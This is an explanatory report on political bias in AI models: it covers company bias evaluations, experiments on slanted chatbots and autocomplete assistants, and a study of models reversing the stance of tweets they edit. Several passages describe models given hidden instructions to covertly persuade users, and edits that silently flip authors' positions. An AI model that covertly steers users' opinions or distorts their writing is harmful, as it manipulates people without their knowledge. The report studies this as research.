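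OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT answers in real use showed signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because most answers have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that 5.75 per cent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues. If a similar share of ChatGPT answers did, fewer than 0.2 per cent of those answers would show signs of bias. That is still very low, but the estimate depends on the grader detecting bias correctly.

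The most basic criticism is that the test has no definition of political bias. OpenAI promises an "operational definition" in its post but then lists five ways bias can appear. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* notes that the industry has no agreed definition, but a company can still state the one it uses. The missing definition matters most for asymmetric coverage, which counts as bias only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". People disagree, for example, about whether a claim about immigrant crime is legitimate. In practice, the standard comes from OpenAI's Model Spec and from reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate it, though even those answers didn't score zero for bias.

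The test therefore combines two baselines, equal treatment of users with different slants and OpenAI's own view of which positions deserve coverage. A bias that both OpenAI's staff and its grading model overlook won't show up in the score. The overall score also doesn't distinguish left-wing from right-wing bias, so readers can't tell from "30 per cent less bias" which way the remaining bias leans. The main results cover only American English and exclude web search.

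### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic released its paired-prompt test in November 2025, while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against what it called "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). The test has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 American political topics, in nine task types that include essays, analysis and funny stories.

Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* uses a grading model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to read both answers in a pair and choose between "A is better", "B is better" and "similarly helpful". The grader judges essays on evidence and persuasiveness, and stories on creativity and quality. A pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above 0.5. The tested model's score is the percentage of pairs that pass.

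| Model | Tested with its company's system prompt? | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 97% |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 94% |
| GPT-5 | No | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 66% |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because Claude had a system prompt with instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic acknowledges that such prompts can make an appreciable difference. The Claude grader showed no obvious sign of favouring its own family, since Gemini and Grok scored slightly higher than Claude.

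Anthropic also checked the grader against other models on a smaller sample. GPT-5 agreed with it on 92 per cent of pairs, compared with 85 per cent agreement in a similar exercise with human graders. Most pairs were even-handed, so two graders would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for this, was 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only said the issue was complex, while Claude failed it because the other side had received real help. The two graders therefore applied somewhat different standards of even-handedness, even with the same instructions.

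The baseline is equal treatment, and here too the score doesn't show which side a model favours. A model that scores 95 per cent fails about 68 pairs, and it would get the same score whether all 68 favoured the left or half favoured each side. The grader's choices between A and B would show the direction, and anyone can rerun the test because Anthropic has published the prompts.

The test doesn't detect false balance and may encourage it. A separate measure gives the percentage of answers that acknowledge opposing views. Each answer gets a rating from 1 (a clear, confident argument) to 5 (so much hedging that the position is hard to make out), and ratings of 4 and 5 count towards the percentage. Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports it issues with new models, treat a higher percentage as better. That may be sensible for questions about values, but on a question about crime rates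 it rewards a model for sounding unsure of something researchers know.

One of Anthropic's training traits for Claude is to answer so that people could "neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal", which creates a similar risk. In the imaginary country, the true crime rate would sound liberal to many people, and a model could avoid sounding liberal by stating the rate vaguely. Anthropic also tells Claude to be accurate, but the two aims can conflict.

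Scores have continued to rise. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reported 95 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. Its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reported 98.3 per cent without a system prompt, up from 94.9 per cent for Mythos 5, and a fall in refusals from 5.1 to 2.1 per cent. Most of the gain came from funny stories and requests to persuade the user. In October, Anthropic announced 99 per cent for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

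*Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, could not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for the 99% score. The site ran its own test on Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and a judge from outside Anthropic passed them on 34 to 36 of the 36 pairs. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a model that failed 8 per cent of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing all 36.

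At 99 per cent, only about 14 of the original 1,350 pairs would fail, so the test can hardly distinguish the newest models any more. It also can't measure what a model says when nobody asks for a side. A model can write equally good speeches for both parties on request and still favour one of them when a user simply asks a question. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 was within about a percentage point of Sonnet 4.6 on even-handedness, yet in *The Washington Post*'s test the same month, Opus 4.8 often gave only left-leaning arguments.

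## Do slanted answers change readers' opinions?

A political lean in a model's answers affects public opinion only if readers adopt some of it. Researchers test this by randomly assigning people to different texts or chatbots and comparing their opinions afterwards. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a clear difference in their opinions probably comes from what they read.

### Reading a summary

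*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to everyday use. In it, 1,912 Americans read short accounts of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for five days, and of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

Each participant read either Wikipedia's accounts or one of three versions by OpenAI's GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers told the model only to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they first gave it a list of survey questions with typically liberal or conservative answers. All the accounts were factually accurate. Participants then gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored these from 1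 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 more liberal |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 more liberal |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | 0.13 more conservative |

A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely people's answers vary, so researchers can use it to compare studies that use different scales. A difference of 0.14 SD is small. If opinions follow a bell curve, a random reader of the default summaries would be more liberal than a random Wikipedia reader about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference.

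Shu and colleagues distinguish latent bias, which appears when nobody has asked for a slant, from the bias that an explicit instruction produces. In this experiment, latent bias had about half the effect of an instruction to be liberal.

The liberal version moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21 points. The conservative version had a significant effect only on conservatives. Liberals didn't react against it by moving further left.

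The default version had no significant effect within any of the three groups. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further statistical test moderately favoured no effect in each group. So the result for latent bias, which matters most for ordinary chatbot use, is also the least certain.

The choice of Wikipedia as the comparison matters too. In a companion study, *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) say they don't consider Wikipedia or any other source unbiased. They also found that people remembered more facts from AI summaries than from Wikipedia, perhaps because the summaries had shorter sentences and were easier to read. A clearer account of a strike might make readers more sympathetic to the strikers even without a slant.

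A difference in clarity is unlikely to explain the 0.31-point gap between the liberal and conservative versions, because the same model wrote both. This gap is the experiment's best evidence that framing can change opinions without false statements, but it comes from only two events, both left-wing protests. GPT-4o also tended to frame other events liberally by default, including anti-union protests, but the researchers didn't test how those summaries affected readers.

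### Talking to a slanted model

Questioning a chatbot gives people more chances to notice a slant but also exposes them to more of it. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats each talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. Hidden text added to the participants' messages created the slant. Participants knew they were talking to an AI model but weren't told it might be biased.

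In one task, participants gave their opinions on two obscure topics before and after learning about them. Conservatives usually favour one topic, such as covenant marriage, which makes divorce harder, and liberals the other, such as the Lacey Act, a wildlife law from 1900. About 80 per cent of the opening messages just asked what the topic was, as people might when using a search engine.

The slanted models shifted opinions in both parties. On the conservative topics, Democrats who talked to the conservative model became more supportive than those who talked to the neutral one, and Republicans who talked to the liberal model became less supportive. On the liberal topics, the conservative model reduced support among both parties, but the liberal model had no more effect than the neutral one, which itself moved both parties in a liberal direction. The neutral model's effect could come from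 latent bias in GPT-3.5, or people may have liked the policies once they understood them.

In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money between public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. They showed the model a draft budget, discussed it and made a final decision. Democrats who used the conservative model cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

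These are big changes for conversations that averaged about five exchanges. However, few people hold strong views on an imaginary city's budget, and 48 per cent of participants invited persuasion by asking the model for its opinion. The researchers had also told the models to take a side, so the results are a poor guide to how much an ordinary default would change people's opinions.

Fisher and colleagues used a newer model to classify the arguments in the budget conversations. The slanted and neutral models used much the same persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values, but framed the issues differently. The conservative model's answers had more about safety and security, for example. The difference was mostly in emphasis, as with the two summaries of the train drivers' strike.

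*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), a small exploratory experiment on American defence spending, reports a backfire effect, in which people move away from the view a chatbot promotes. The larger experiments found little sign of this.

### Labels, knowledge and warnings

In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, slightly more than half of the people who talked to a biased model later said it was biased, but they were influenced about as much as those who hadn't noticed. People who said they knew more than average about AI seemed somewhat less affected, though the clearest evidence for this came only from Democrats discussing conservative topics. The people who reported knowing more may also have differed from other participants in ways unrelated to AI.

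A common proposal is to label AI-written text. Karell and colleagues told half their readers whether a person or an AI model had written the summaries, and found that this made no significant difference to how many facts people remembered. This result is little evidence about persuasion, since someone can remember a text and still reject its point of view.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a GPT-4o message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed the increase by 0.11 points compared with no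 label (95 per cent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so a large effect of the label is unlikely.

The label may have failed because it identified the writer but gave readers no reason to distrust the argument. Calling the model an expert may even have made the message more persuasive. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) found that labels made content seem less accurate but otherwise had limited effects.

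Warnings about bias work better. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, while ChatGPT argued for the consensus view among economists. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed against their party. The strongest version of this warning, which also linked OpenAI's chief executive to the other party, reduced persuasion by 28 per cent. Participants who saw it wrote more and argued back more.

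Orchinik and Rand (2026) found a larger effect in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, a short warning that people can prompt models to persuade, and that models may present information selectively, cut opinion change by about half. This is better evidence than Fisher and colleagues' finding about AI knowledge because the researchers assigned the warning at random.

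In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, telling people which way the model would argue did not work significantly better than a general warning. But DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a warning about bias against the reader's party worked better than a note about bias in general. The wording of the general warnings may explain the difference. DiGiuseppe and Robison's note added that AI companies try to correct bias, which is reassuring, while Orchinik and Rand's warning mentioned manipulation.

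Warnings can also make people resist accurate information. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, 34 per cent of people who saw no warning gave up their misconception entirely, compared with 22 per cent of those who saw the strongest warning. Participants in both studies read the warning just before the conversation. A permanent notice at the bottom of a chat window would probably have less effect, because regular users would stop reading it.

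### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Karell described the effects of the history summaries as modest, but added that they "could compound" for people who often use chatbots for factual information. A slight push in every conversation might add up to a large change that users never notice, but only a long experiment can test this.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After participants had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. One group's chatbot received a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional payments to everyone, at most once per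 conversation, in a sentence or two, when the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in a referendum. The open conversation changed the vote by 21 percentage points, and the hidden argument changed it by 1 point, which wasn't statistically significant.

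One reason for the gap is that the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income, which it mentioned in only about 3.4 per cent of the conversations in the hidden-argument group. After five weeks, two thirds of that group had seen no mention of it, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to the app. Still, 40 per cent of the group never encountered the subject. Velez and colleagues had picked basic income partly because it fits easily into conversations about work and money. Abortion came up in only 0.04 per cent of conversations.

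Rarity is only part of the explanation, because Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068 SD even on people whom the chatbot reached with the intended argument. The hidden arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 for the open argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that length and speed matter a lot. Limiting the AI persuaders to messages of about 50 words at human writing speed reduced the effect by 4.2 points on a 100-point scale.

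The results also count against the idea that small pushes add up. Weekly surveys showed no growing effect over the eight weeks. Velez and colleagues used earlier chats to predict which participants would give the chatbot the most openings to persuade them. The top third went on to have more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further than the bottom third's. Even the top third averaged fewer than two such conversations, though, so the study can't show what effect fifty would have.

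Users in the hidden-persuasion group were also slightly more likely to feel that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder might change more opinions, but it would also risk losing more customers.

### What the field experiment leaves open

Comparing 1 point with 21 somewhat exaggerates the difference. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas many people in the hidden-argument group had last heard about basic income days or weeks earlier. Among those whose chats had offered an opening for the argument in the 24 hours before the final survey, the hidden argument had an effect of about 0.10 SD. That is three times the overall figure but less than a third of the effect of the open conversation.

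More importantly, the experiment tested a chatbot that slips a subject into conversations about something else. A political lean in a default usually shows up when someone asks directly about a political subject, such as rent control. The whole answer may then favour one side, and it can be long and full of facts.

A pilot by Velez and colleagues is closer to this situation. They gave some users a chatbot with hidden instructions to stress the benefits of social media for mental health and to leave out the harms unless the user raised them. The other users got a chatbot that gave a balanced account. The researchers paid users to discuss social media, so most presumably did.

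The slanted version moved opinions by 0.17 SD, about five times as much as the eight weeks of hidden argument about basic income. The effect fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and to 0.03 SD after nine, when it was no longer statistically significant. So a slanted answer to a question people are discussing can noticeably influence their opinions, at least for a few weeks.

Nobody has yet run an equally long experiment on a model that leans the same way on every political topic. The effects might add up if the answers taught people a general outlook, or they might stay small because most people rarely ask about politics. Velez and colleagues changed only the system prompt, but a company could also train a model to be more persuasive. Their participants knew that they were in a study and that they might see persuasive material, which may have made them harder to persuade.

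### Comparing the effects

| Study | What people did | Model | When measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues, default | Read two summaries | GPT-4o | Straight afterwards | 0.10 on a 1–5 scale (0.14 SD) |
| Shu and colleagues, liberal version | Read two summaries | GPT-4o | Straight afterwards | 0.21 on a 1–5 scale (0.28 SD) |
| Fisher and colleagues, budget task | Discussed a draft budget | GPT-3.5 | Straight afterwards | Up to 6.6 percentage points of a budget |
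| Gallegos and colleagues | Read one openly persuasive message | GPT-4o | Straight afterwards | 9.74 on a 0–100 scale |
| Velez and colleagues, pilot | Discussed social media | DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5 | During the pilot | 0.17 SD |
| Velez and colleagues, pilot | Discussed social media | DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5 | Nine weeks later | 0.03 SD |
| Velez and colleagues, hidden argument | Used a chatbot for eight weeks | DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5 | At the end | 0.05 on a 1–5 scale (0.034 SD) |
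| Velez and colleagues, open argument | Had one conversation | Survey chatbot | Straight afterwards | 0.49 on a 1–5 scale (0.36 SD) |

The figures aren't perfectly comparable, because the topics differ and people hold some opinions more firmly than others. The default summaries had a fairly small effect, even though most of these studies used unfamiliar or uncontroversial topics, on which opinions should be easy to change. The effect on opinions about abortion or a presidential candidate would probably be smaller.

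Most of the larger measured effects come from surveys that people answered right after reading or chatting, when the model's arguments were fresh and they hadn't had time to hear counterarguments. Some participants may also give the answer they think the researchers want. Later, people forget details, talk to friends and see other news, so their opinions tend to drift back.

How much of a chatbot's effect on people's opinions lasts varies between studies. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's initial effect on British participants remained after a month. In another experiment, with chatbots that supported Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024, Harris voters moved almost four points out of 100 towards Trump after talking to a pro-Trump bot, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points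 the other way, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* reports that about a third of the effect lasted a month. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a five-minute chat made Democrats feel warmer towards Republicans, but most of that effect had gone within a week.

If people ask a model shortly before they act, it matters less that the effect on their opinions fades over time. A voter who looks up a ballot measure on the way to the polling station, for example, has little time to forget the answer before voting.

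A small average effect can also matter when it applies to many people. Suppose 10 million people vote in a referendum, and 4 million of them use a slanted chatbot that shifts their vote by 1 percentage point. That would make 40,000 people switch sides and change the margin by 80,000 votes, or 0.8 per cent of the total, which is enough to reverse a very close result but would not change the outcome of most referendums.

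The 1-point figure is uncertain, however. The confidence interval in Velez and colleagues' experiment runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect could be zero or several times larger. The calculation also assumes that all 4 million people use chatbots with the same lean. If some of them used Grok and others used ChatGPT, the effects could partly cancel out.

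## Do writing assistants change what writers think?

People also come across AI text while they are writing. Many email programs and word processors have autocomplete, which suggests how a sentence might continue and lets the writer accept by pressing a key. Suppose someone starts a post about rent control with "I think", and the software suggests "it protects families from losing their homes". If she accepts, she has stated that opinion under her own name and may go on to defend it. She also has less reason to ask who wrote those words, and why, than if she had read them in someone else's post.

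### The social media experiment

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) started this line of research. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with hidden instructions to explain either why social media is good for society or why it is bad. When a writer paused for about a second and a half, a suggestion appeared that they could accept word by word.

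Another 500 people then judged the posts sentence by sentence. Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. The effect was largest among the fastest writers, so some participants probably accepted suggestions just to finish sooner. But the effect was still clear among people who spent four to six minutes on their posts.

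Participants then answered a survey about their own opinions. Of those who had written alone, 35 per cent said social media was good for society, compared with 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 SD and the critical one by 0.19 SD. Both shifts were smaller than the effect on the posts, which was about 0.5 SD.

Few participants noticed the slant. Of those who agreed with the assistant's position, 10 per cent considered its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those who disagreed. These groups are approximate because the researchers asked participants about their earlier opinions only after the writing task.

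### The 2026 experiments

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, including Jakesch, published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone. Others had a GPT-3.5 assistant that offered suggestions of about 24 words in favour of testing. A third group read a fixed list of the assistant's arguments and then wrote without help. On a five-point scale, people who had used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who had written alone. The assistant also had a stronger effect than the list.

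The second experiment had 1,097 participants and used GPT-4. The researchers asked for participants' opinions weeks in advance so they could measure how much each person's views changed. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking (a way of extracting oil and gas). The assistant took a liberal or a conservative position depending on the topic. On the death penalty, it argued for abolition. In an example from Science News Explores' *Sneaky*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment.

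People who used the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards its position, while those who wrote alone didn't move. This result makes the evidence much stronger than it was in 2023, when Jakesch and colleagues had tested only one topic, chosen partly because few people held entrenched views on it, whereas many Americans have firm opinions about the death penalty.

Again, most participants didn't notice. Three quarters of those who received slanted suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News Explores, and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

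Half a point is a large effect for so short a task. It is about as large as the shift from one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the eight-week chatbot experiment, and several times as large as the shift from reading GPT-4o's default history summaries. The topics differ, though. The researchers also measured opinions soon after the writing task, so they don't know how long the shift lasts.

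### Displaced thoughts and self-persuasion

One explanation is that suggestions displace the writer's own ideas. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant, then interviewed them while replaying their sessions. Several said they lost their train of thought whenever a suggestion appeared. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one said. Judging a finished sentence took less effort than composing one, and many participants accepted whatever they didn't disagree with.

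One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but accepted suggestions about fake news, harassment and mental health because they "weren't wrong". This is another way of framing an issue. The participant checked each suggestion against their own beliefs, but had no similar check on which subjects the assistant raised.

Bhat and colleagues also reanalysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with an assistant took about 31 per cent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 per cent sooner, so reading and judging suggestions took up much of the time they saved on typing. Those with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections.

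The odds that an essay covered a topic were about four times as high when the assistant had suggested it at least once, and still 1.65 times as high when counting only the words people typed themselves. Some of this association comes from writers influencing the suggestions, since someone who starts a sentence about bullying will get suggestions about bullying. The difference between the critical and favourable groups is better evidence of the assistant's influence, because people were assigned to assistants at random.

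The other main explanation is self-persuasion, in which people come to hold a view by arguing for it. Psychologists have long studied this by having people write essays for positions they oppose. In *Incidental mood state before dissonance induction affects attitude change*, for example, participants who disliked the idea of a four-year bachelor's degree wrote in favour of it after the experimenter told them they could refuse.

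Theories differ on why this might change someone's mind. Cognitive dissonance theory, proposed by the psychologist Leon Festinger, holds that people find conflicting thoughts unpleasant and try to reduce the conflict, as *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction* explains. Someone who has freely praised a policy she dislikes can reduce the conflict by disliking the policy less. According to self-perception theory, people without a firm opinion work out what they think from what they have written. Williams-Ceci also mentioned "biased scanning" to Dolan, meaning that writing for one side makes that side's arguments come to mind more easily.

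The comparison with the fixed list is evidence against the simplest explanation, that people just learned new arguments, because the list gave them the arguments too. But it doesn't rule that explanation out. People may have paid more attention to the autocomplete suggestions than to the list. Autocomplete presents arguments one at a time, when they fit the sentence, and in the 2023 sessions suggestions were on screen for almost two minutes of a four-minute task.

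About 30 per cent of those with the assistant in the standardised testing experiment accepted none of its text, and their opinions shifted too. This comparison is less reliable than the main one, because people who refuse suggestions may differ from other participants in many ways. But if the result is right, people don't need to adopt the assistant's words for their opinions to shift. The result fits displacement better than self-persuasion, although self-persuasion could still play a part, because these people also wrote essays and the suggestions may have influenced what they covered. Two of the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed disliked a suggestion and wrote a rebuttal, which kept them on the assistant's topic.

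Dissonance probably matters less here than in the classic experiments, because most writers kept only sentences they found acceptable. Self-perception and biased scanning seem more plausible, and either could work together with displacement. One interviewee accepted the assistant's general sentence about social media connecting people all over the world, felt that it needed support, and added a personal experience that became the best evidence for it.

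Williams-Ceci says that the team didn't design its experiments to find the mechanism. Knowing the mechanism would help predict the effect of newer tools. Many people now ask a chatbot for a complete draft, which leaves them with less to write. Full drafts should change users' opinions less than autocomplete does if self-persuasion through writing is the main cause, but could change them more if displacement is.

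### A slant made for the experiment

In all of these experiments the researchers slanted the assistant on purpose. Raters found that 86 per cent of the full sentences suggested by the 2023 assistants took the intended side. GPT-3 had at first gone along with participants who argued strongly for the opposite view, so Jakesch and colleagues inserted a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence to pull the next suggestion back to the intended side.

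An ordinary assistant has no such instruction, so it would more often continue in the direction the writer had chosen. That could reinforce people's opinions without pushing everyone the same way. A default lean probably has the most influence on people who haven't decided what to say, since their text gives the model little to follow.

The experiments therefore show what a company could do with a slanted assistant, but are a poor guide to what ordinary defaults do. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar contrast. Models instructed to argue for a side changed the attitudes of people who talked to them, but any effect of everyday, unsteered use was too small for the study to detect. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary models alter how a writer's opinions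 come across to readers, but that doesn't mean the writer's own opinions have changed.

Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their participants' views was probably temporary. They also point out that people use real assistants repeatedly, whereas their participants had a single session. Repetition might strengthen the effect, but the effect did not build up in the eight-week chatbot experiment, and no comparable study of autocomplete exists yet.

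### Why warnings failed

In the second 2026 experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift, and Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that "nothing helped". With 1,097 people divided between several groups, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but it should have detected a large one.

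Warnings worked much better in the chatbot experiments, and Orchinik and Rand's did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally. Chatbot users may find persuasion easier to resist because they can see that the argument is someone else's. A user who has read a warning can argue back, as DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants did, but a writer using autocomplete has nobody to argue with. Even if she checks that she agrees with each suggestion, she can end up with a one-sided essay because she never sees the suggestions a balanced assistant would have made.

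The wording of the warnings may also have mattered. Naaman describes the warning to writers as a statement that the AI would be biased, but Scientific American calls it a warning about misinformation, and Science News Explores compares it to the notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes". Orchinik and Rand warned specifically that a model may present information selectively. People looking for false statements won't find any in accurate arguments for one side. Giving writers and chatbot users the same warning would show how much of the difference comes from the wording.

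Two other studies offer some support for the finding. Röttger and colleagues had 669 British writers edit AI drafts of their political opinions and showed some of them pop-up notices, one of which said that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme. Without a notice, writers edited about 23 per cent of drafts, and the notices did not reliably change that share or how often writers preferred the AI version to their own. In a shopping experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people largely kept the choices a chatbot had steered them to, even after learning how it had done so. Disclosure afterwards may come too late, because by then people have their own reasons for the choice or opinion.

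For writing assistants, disclosure looks like a weak remedy. A company could announce that its assistant favours one side on fracking and continue to shift its users' opinions. Letting users reject suggestions doesn't protect them much either if those who reject every one are still influenced. Disclosure does help, because it lets people switch assistants or turn suggestions off, and lets critics pressure the company. But those benefits depend on people acting on the information before they start writing.

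People who keep using the tool need a less slanted assistant or a different design. Bhat and colleagues suggest using autocomplete only when the writer's direction is already clear, and using a sidebar for suggestions that introduce a new topic or position, preferably with alternatives. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would work if it appeared next to the slanted suggestion. Neither idea has experimental support so far. As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before turning to AI. That should guard against displacement, but it means starting without help, when many people want it most.

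## Can small biases shift opinion across a society?

When someone writes a post with an AI model's help, any slant in the post reaches everyone who reads it, including people who never use AI. Those readers may then write posts that lean slightly further the same way, and a model may edit those too. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models slant the posts they edit, then calculates how this could shift opinion across a social network.

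### Slanted edits

The researchers collected short human-written texts on 13 contested topics, such as abortion, gun control, nuclear energy, feminism and Donald Trump. In the main experiment, four small open models from the Llama, Ministral, Gemma and Qwen families either turned a one-sentence argument into a social media post or improved an existing tweet. The system prompt told them to keep the user's voice and meaning.

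The researchers measured stance with five programs, each of which estimates how likely a text is to be in favour of the topic by comparing it with human-written examples for and against. A weighted average of the five estimates gives a score from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and it put 87 per cent of the tweets and 90 per cent of the arguments on the correct side. The bias of an edit is the score after it minus the score before. For example, a wry tweet from a feminist about being called ugly scored 0.70, and Llama's version, which described her as "proud" and "unapologetically beautiful", scored 0.97.

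Most of Gemma's edits to tweets about feminism moved them towards "in favour", whichever side the author was on. Clearer writing alone would not explain this, because it would push posts on each side further apart. It may still account for some of the change, since a score like this measures how clearly a post takes a side as well as how strongly.

Gemma showed a statistically significant bias on all six topics in the tweet-editing task. Llama and Ministral showed similar patterns, while the smaller Qwen model was mostly unbiased except on feminism. Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* that the models tended to favour gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism and to oppose atheism and the death penalty.

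These averages leave out edits that reversed the author's position, because few people would publish them. But such reversals were common, and they went in one direction much more often than the other. The table compares Gemma 3 12B with OpenAI's more recent GPT-5.6 Luna, one of five additional models the researchers tested. The figures for gun control and the death penalty come from the drafting task, and the rest from tweets.

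| Topic | Gemma: against became in favour | Gemma: in favour became against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against became in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna: in favour became against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
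| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |

Some reversals look like misreadings. One tweet mocked the UN for finding it alarming that ice cracks in summer, and ended with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral took the sarcasm literally and wrote a post calling for climate action. Others are harder to excuse, such as when Llama turned a tweet with the hashtag "#AbortionIsMurder" into one with "#ProChoice".

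Gemma's tweet edits moved towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, including both Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, so "left-wing lean" doesn't fully describe the results. A habit of making posts more upbeat might explain part of this movement, particularly as one of the three requests was to make the post "more engaging", but it can't explain the shift against the death penalty.

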